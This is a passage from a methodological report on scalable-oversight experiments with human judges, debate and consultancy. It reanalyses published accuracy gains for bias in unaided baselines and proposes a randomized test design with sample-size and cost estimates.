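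One group in this round saw a simple debate, in which the AI argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it wasn't. Their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below the unaided group's. Debate did worse here than in either experiment with before-and-after answers. Part of the reason may be that the unaided raters had access to the web, which made the baseline stronger. The debate was also weaker, with only one round, a model that hadn't been trained to argue both sides, and text so long that people may have ignored it.

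### Paying unaided raters to be right

Jain and colleagues also ran an incentive test, which the first study by Recchia and colleagues did not. They offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. One of the groups offered this bonus worked without AI help.

| Condition, on the 280 hardest sentences | No bonus | Bonus |
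|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Measured gain | 6.0 points | 3.5 points |

Unaided accuracy was 1.6 points higher with the bonus, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The measured gain from assistance was significant without the bonus but not with it. Jain and colleagues conclude that the bonus reduced the benefit of assistance, but their data don't establish this. The difference between the two gains is smaller than its standard error on the log-odds scale they used for their tests.

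The test also can't rule out a large effect of effort. The 95% interval for the bonus's effect on unaided accuracy runs from roughly 3 points lower to 8 points higher, and the upper end is larger than the assistant's entire benefit.

There is some evidence that raters responded to the bonus. They spent longer on each sentence when they could earn one. On sentences that the AI had judged wrongly, which were also harder for people, unaided accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. The accuracy gain is barely significant (p = 0.049) and is one of several comparisons, so it could easily be chance.

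A bonus with an 80% threshold may also be a weak incentive for someone who usually gets two-thirds of the answers right, because she may decide the target is out of reach and work as before. Paying for each correct answer would give everyone a reason to try harder. In the later wave of the second study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers received $15 per correct answer. The control group's accuracy was 74% with and without this payment, but these people could see GPT-4's answers, and other instructions changed at the same time.

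The bonus experiment is still the most direct evidence from oversight research on how much effort can change an unaided score, and it shows no sign of an enormous effect on this task. But it measures how people respond to money, and they may respond differently to knowing that a critic will check their work.

### A baseline that rose by itself

For the third round, the researchers opened the task to the whole pool of workers, many of whom had done it before. Unaided accuracy rose to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the 280 hardest, it rose from 67.3% in the second round to 74.1%. That rise of almost 7 points is slightly larger than the benefit from the best form of assistance.

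Search results and quoted evidence no longer helped, and the fullest version of the assistant, which also showed the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now made people less accurate. People using it were right on 70.0% of the hardest sentences, 4 percentage points lower than people without help. The AI's verdicts were right on only about 60% of these sentences, so following them could lower accuracy more for people who had become better at the task.

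All of this could be true even if unaided raters didn't react to the comparison. In the earlier notation, practice changes $A_0$, while undercalling and rivalry change the effort $e_0$. The unaided score $A_0(e_0)$ alone can't show whether $A_0$ or $e_0$ has changed.

Practice is the most obvious explanation, and the workers had also done fact-checking tasks for other teams. Some may have learned how to search for evidence from the AI assistant in an earlier round. Less able workers may also have left the pool while better ones kept coming back, which could have raised average performance without any individual improving.

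People may also have put in more effort. In the first round, they rated about 25 sentences an hour. In the third round, which used the same sentences, one unaided group and three assisted groups together averaged 13. Assistance slows people down, but it probably doesn't explain the whole change. If the unaided group had kept its old pace, the assisted groups would have averaged only about nine sentences an hour. Yet the average was 14 in the second round, when nine of the ten groups had help and the sentences were harder. So the unaided raters had probably slowed down too, perhaps because they had learned to check more thoroughly.

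The third round also did less to prevent raters from reacting to the comparison. Workers could take part in more than one experiment, so some of the unaided raters had probably used the assistant before and knew what help they weren't getting.

The rising baseline affects one of the main results. Jain and colleagues tested a combined system that used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and a majority vote of human raters when it wasn't. The system was right 91.3% of the time with assisted raters and 89.3% with unaided raters. But the unaided ratings came from the first round, and the assisted ones came from a later experiment open to everyone who had taken part before. They acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the assisted raters' high accuracy.

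In the third round, the researchers collected unaided and assisted ratings at the same time. The combined system was right 90.3% of the time with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw search results and quoted evidence. With a baseline from the same round, the advantage of assistance therefore fell from 2 percentage points to 0.2. The third round had fewer ratings per sentence, so its majority votes aren't fully comparable with the earlier ones.

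## Recalculating oversight gains and testing for the bias

None of the oversight experiments measured how much people's unaided scores depended on knowing that help would follow. The published scores are still enough to calculate how much a gain would change if unaided accuracy had been a few points higher or lower. The figures below are this report's recalculations, not the original researchers' results. They show how sensitive the gains are to people's effort and don't imply that any study made an error.

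### Performance gap recovered

A gain of 15 points means more when only 20 points were available than when 50 were. Some researchers therefore report performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the measured gain divided by the distance from unaided accuracy to a chosen ceiling $C$:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{C - A_0}$$

The measure comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which a strong AI model learned from labels produced by a weaker one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that $A_0$ in that work is the weak model's performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. In an oversight experiment, $A_0$ is a person's unaided score, so it depends on how hard the person tried.

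Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone and 75% of the time after a debate, and the ceiling is expert accuracy, 90%. Debate adds 15 points out of a possible 30, so it recovers half of the gap. If people working carefully alone would have reached 65%, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 25, or 40% of the gap. The gain in points falls by a third, but the share of the gap recovered falls by only a fifth, because the higher unaided score also makes the gap smaller.

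Small gains are proportionally more sensitive to changes in the unaided score. If accuracy after the debate is only 63%, an unaided score of 60% gives a gain of 3 points and a share of 10%. An unaided score of 62% reduces the gain to 1 point and the share to under 4%.

In a sequential design, the share can stay the same even if people skim. The earlier worked example had an AI that corrects 40% of a person's errors. With a ceiling of 100%, the results are:

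| Unaided accuracy in the study | Gain, sequential | Share of gap, sequential | Gain, separate sessions | Share of gap, separate sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (less effort) | 14 points | 40% | 17 points | 49% |
| 70% (ordinary effort) | 12 points | 40% | 12 points | 40% |
| 75% (extra effort) | 10 points | 40% | 7 points | 28% |

The sequential share is always 40% because the gap consists of the person's errors, and the AI corrects 40% of them however many there are. This holds only if the ceiling is 100% and the AI corrects careless errors at the same rate as other errors. With a ceiling of 90%, the sequential shares would be 56%, 60% and 67%, so skimming would make the gain look larger and the share smaller.

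The choice of ceiling can change the measured gain more than people's effort on the unaided task does. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), people were right 60% of the time from the question alone and 88% after a debate, which closes 70% of the gap to perfect accuracy. If the ceiling is instead the 92.5% that an expert AI judge reached in the same work, the debate closes 86% of the gap. If more effort raised the unaided score by 5 points, the share of the gap to perfect accuracy would fall from 70% to 66%.

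### What a five-point shift would do to published gains

The table shows four gains from oversight experiments and how much of each would remain if careful unaided work had scored 5 points higher and the assisted score had stayed the same. The ceiling is 100%.

| Experiment | Unaided and assisted accuracy | Gain | Gain after the shift | Share of gap | Share after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
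| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3%, 57.6% | 16.3 points | 11.3 points | 28% | 21% |
| Recchia and colleagues, chatbot, Study 1 | 55%, 71% | 16 points | 11 points | 36% | 28% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2%, 70.1% | 6.9 points | 1.9 points | 19% | 6% |
| Jain and colleagues, search results and quotes, hardest sentences | 67.3%, 73.3% | 6.0 points | 1.0 point | 18% | 4% |

Nobody knows whether the shift in these experiments was 5 points, zero or in the other direction. Five points is not an extreme value, since the results of Jain and colleagues' bonus test were consistent with payment raising unaided raters' accuracy by as much as 8 points. They were also consistent with no improvement.

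A 5-point shift is also less plausible for Carro's judges, who had nothing to consult, than for the raters in the Google DeepMind study, who could search the web.

### Three ways to measure the same debate

The debate experiment by Carro and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the comparison. Of the 92 judges in the main debate group, 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards, a gain of 16.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 26).

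A group that starts below chance can improve without learning anything. If the judges had ignored the debate and tossed a coin for their second answers, their accuracy would have risen from 41.3% to 50% on average, a gain of 8.7 points. They clearly weren't tossing coins, since that would have changed about half of the answers and only 23 judges changed theirs.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An unusually low score tends to be followed by one closer to average. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, show that subtracting the first score from the second doesn't remove this effect. If the treated group starts low by chance, a useless treatment will appear to work. Their formulas are for continuous scores, but a low start can mislead in the same way when answers are either right or wrong. How much it misleads here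 depends on why the judges were wrong. Someone who guessed might guess differently next time, while someone with a firm false belief would probably give the same answer again.

Two other groups in the experiment, with 232 judges in total, also answered a question, read a debate about it and answered again before discussing it with others. Including them gives a better estimate of the gain because the result no longer relies on one group with low initial accuracy. Across all 324 judges, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10.2 points with an interval of about 5 to 16. If more care would have made the first answers 5 points more accurate, about 5 points of gain would remain, and the interval would just include zero.

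Researchers can also compare debate with consultancy, either by final accuracy or by how much accuracy changed. The table gives both comparisons for the original 92 debate judges and the 80 consultancy judges. It also shows the effect of people undercalling by 5 points on their first answers, assuming their final answers would have been the same.

| Comparison | Result | 95% interval | If both groups undercalled | If only the debate group did |
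|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, after minus before | 16.3 points | 7 to 26 | 11.3 points | 11.3 points |
| Final accuracy, debate minus consultancy | 8.9 points | −6 to 24 | 8.9 points | 8.9 points |
| Change under debate minus change under consultancy | 18.8 points | 2 to 36 | 18.8 points | 13.8 points |

Comparing only final accuracy avoids the problem with first answers. The result can still be wrong if one group knew more to begin with, and the interval is wide enough to include no benefit from debate.

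Comparing the two groups' changes in score removes any undercalling they share, because equal undercalling lowers both first scores by the same amount. But more than half of the 18.8-point difference comes from the groups' unequal starts. The consultancy judges began 9.9 points ahead and the debate judges finished 8.9 points ahead, and this comparison counts both gaps as the effect of debate. The 18.8 figure is too high if the consultancy judges' initial lead was luck that would have disappeared anyway, but about right if the debate judges really knew less and would have stayed behind without the debate.

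Clifton and Clifton recommend adjusting for the first score according to how well it predicts the final one. Let $b$ be the difference in final accuracy between judges who were right at first and judges who were wrong at first. The adjusted advantage of debate is then

$$8.9 + b \times 9.9$$

This is the difference in final accuracy when $b$ is 0, and the difference between the changes in accuracy when $b$ is 1. Under debate, judges who started right were 54 percentage points more likely to finish right than judges who started wrong. Under consultancy, the gap was 15 points. A weighted average puts $b$ at about 0.36 and the advantage of debate at about 12 points. These estimates are rough because the method assumes $b$ is the same in both groups.

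When all 324 debate judges are included, it matters less whether we compare final accuracy or the change in accuracy. Debate then beats consultancy by 9.9 points in final accuracy and 12.7 points in the change. Both intervals still include zero, mainly because there were only 80 consultancy judges.

### When the bias cancels

Someone choosing between two oversight methods doesn't need to know exactly how well people do alone. If researchers compare debate and consultancy with the same unaided score $A_0$, then

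$$(A_{\text{debate}} - A_0) - (A_{\text{consultancy}} - A_0) = A_{\text{debate}} - A_{\text{consultancy}}$$

An error in $A_0$ makes both gains too large or too small by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Researchers can therefore be more confident in the ranking than in the size of either gain.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a study of mammogram readers, uses similar reasoning. It acknowledges that readers are more alert when they know they are being tested, so their scores may not predict everyday practice, but suggests that comparing two ways of reading may still be valid because the same bias affects both. It also points out that alert readers miss fewer cancers, which leaves fewer for the software to find. A bias that affects both ways of reading can therefore still change the size of the difference between them.

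Suppose debate leads people to correct 50% of their errors and a critic leads them to correct 30%. If people are right 70% of the time without help, the gains are 15 and 9 points. If they skim in both conditions and their unaided accuracy is only 65%, a sequential study would measure gains of 17.5 and 10.5 points. Debate would still be ahead, but by 7 points instead of 6.

Ranking methods by gain can give the wrong order if people expect more help from one method and put less effort into their unaided answers before it. Suppose people who expect a consultancy work carefully, score 70% unaided and finish at 77%. If they expected a debate instead, they would skim, score 66% unaided and finish at 76%. The gain is 10 points for debate and 7 for consultancy, although consultancy produces better final answers.

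Some evidence suggests that people rely more on better help, though it concerns their effort while they have that help. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a study in which more experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI. With a higher-quality AI, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel".

Researchers can check for unequal effort by comparing first answers between conditions, as Almog did in his image-sorting experiment. In Carro's experiment, 48.9% of the 413 judges who were about to read a debate were right at first, compared with 51.3% of the 80 who were about to talk to a consultant. This difference doesn't suggest a large gap in effort, but its confidence interval runs from 14 points lower to 10 points higher for the debate group.

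A better solution is to prevent the difference by telling judges that they will get one of two kinds of help and revealing which only after their first answer. Both groups then have the same expectations, so any undercalling should be the same too.

Even a correct ranking doesn't show that the better method is useful. Recchia and colleagues point out that consultancy can lead judges to trust the AI too much. They cite earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Suppose accuracy with debate is 70% for both weak and strong models, while accuracy with consultancy falls from 66% to 58%. Debate's advantage triples from 4 to 12 points, although debate hasn't improved. An alternative baseline is double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer but the two AIs don't respond to each other. Recchia and colleagues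 report that a project that tried several baselines found double consultancy to be the strongest.

### A test for debate studies

Researchers could measure undercalling directly by adding groups with different expectations to an ordinary debate experiment. The judges should have material to examine, such as documents they can open, so that effort can affect their answers.

1. **Set the range in advance.** Before collecting data, the researchers preregister the effort shifts they consider plausible, for example that careful unaided accuracy is between 2 points lower and 5 points higher than people's first answers. They commit to reporting the gain across this range. A measured gain of 13 points would become 8 to 15 points.
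2. **Test everyone without AI.** Each judge answers some practice questions before learning what her group will get. The researchers later use these scores to adjust for differences in skill.
3. **Assign expectations at random.** Judges learn that they will certainly get no debate, that they have a 50% chance of one for each question, or that they will always get one. Judges in a fourth group learn that they will answer every question twice without any help.
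4. **Collect and pay for first answers.** Every judge chooses an answer and states her confidence. She earns 50 cents if her first answer is right and another 50 cents if her final answer is right. If she gets no second attempt, her first answer counts as both.
5. **Reveal whether a debate follows.** Judges with a 50% chance find out only after they have committed to an answer.
6. **Collect final answers.** Judges with a debate read it and answer again. Judges in the fourth group reread the question and documents and answer again.
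7. **Record the work.** The software logs the time before each answer and which documents the judge opened, so that the researchers can see what changed if accuracy did.

The screen should look the same in every group until judges give their first answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group a placeholder with the same layout. An empty panel labelled "debate" would remind some judges that help is coming, so researchers should show everyone either a neutral panel or no panel at all.

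Judges should also have to choose an answer, because AI can affect whether people answer at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 3,132 people in five experiments were asked hard questions about films and could always decline to answer. Those with access to AI advice almost never declined, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying for accuracy improved their answers but also made them consult and follow the AI less often. Researchers who pay for first answers should therefore offer the same rates in every group, or they can't separate the effect of expecting a debate from the effect of money.

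Here are invented results for the four groups:

| What judges expect | First answers right | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| No debate, one answer | 70% | (same answer) |
| No debate, two answers | 68% | 71% |
| Possible debate | 67% | 79% when a debate follows |
| Certain debate | 65% | 78% |

An ordinary before-and-after study would include only the last group and report a gain of 13 points. But judges who expected no second attempt were right 70% of the time, so the debate procedure adds 8 points to ordinary unaided work. The other 5 points come from undercalling. Judges lost 2 of those points because they expected a second attempt, and another 3 because they expected a debate. In the fourth group, rereading alone brought judges to 71%, so debate adds 7 points to what a second look achieves.

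This test would show whether undercalling persists when a study pays for first answers. Most oversight experiments didn't pay for them, and undercalling may have been worse there. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the test, paying only for final answers.

The researchers could also test for rivalry by dividing the group that gives one answer and telling only half of its members that their scores will be compared with those of people who read debates.

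### How many judgments the test needs

The main comparison is between the first answers of judges who expect no debate and those who are certain to get one. For two groups with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent judgments needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With accuracies of 70% and 65%, each group needs about 1,370 judgments.

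A study needs more judgments than this if the same person gives several of them. If each judge answers $m$ questions and the correlation between results from the same judge is $\rho$, researchers need to multiply the number of judgments by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 20 questions and an assumed correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.95.

| Aim | Independent judgments per group | Judgments per group at 20 per judge | Judges per group |
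|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a 5-point shift | 1,370 | 2,680 | 134 |
| Detect it at a 0.5% threshold | 2,330 | 4,540 | 227 |
| Show that the shift is under 2 points | 8,990 | 17,530 | 877 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the stricter 0.5% threshold for new causal claims. The last row is an equivalence test and assumes no shift at all. This test is far more demanding than detecting a shift, so a study that can detect a 5-point shift can't also show that any remaining bias is negligible.

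All four groups together would need about 540 judges and 10,700 judgments. Carro's groups of 92 and 80 judges, with one question each, would usually detect only a difference of 21 points or more. Even a study with 540 judges couldn't reliably divide a 5-point shift into 2 points from having a second attempt and 3 from expecting a debate, because detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,800 independent judgments per group and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 8,400.

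These numbers are a starting point. *Sample size tables for computer-aided detection studies* (2011) takes a similar approach for medical reader studies, using rough estimates from two large earlier studies. A pilot study would show how much judges differ, and adjusting for the practice scores could reduce the number of judges needed. Researchers with a small budget could run only the two groups in the main comparison, with about 270 judges in total.

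### What the test would cost

The cost depends mostly on how long each question takes, so the tasks on which effort matters most are the most expensive to test. At five minutes a question and $16 an hour, 10,700 judgments would cost about $14,000 before bonuses. At the $17.50 a question that Recchia and colleagues paid freelancers for longer research, the same number of judgments would cost about $190,000.

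The work would also be less like real oversight. An overseer at a company normally knows whether she has an AI critic, and nobody pays her separately for the opinion she forms before reading its comments. Judges who are told their chance of getting help and offered a bonus for their first answer may think more about their effort than they would at work.

Researchers could save money by promising everyone a debate and then withholding it, because they could collect first answers without producing any debates. The guidelines allow such deception only if an ethics board approves it and participants receive an explanation afterwards. Deception could also spoil later experiments, because online workers who have learned not to believe such promises may stop skimming when they hear one. The design above avoids deception by keeping every promise.

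Not telling the no-debate group about the other groups is a milder form of concealment, but it may still conflict with the guidelines' advice to tell participants how AI is involved. The researchers could state in the consent form that some people in the study will work with AI, but this might provoke the rivalry or resentment they want to avoid. With an ethics board's approval, they could instead describe only the judge's own task at the start and explain the rest of the study when she finishes.
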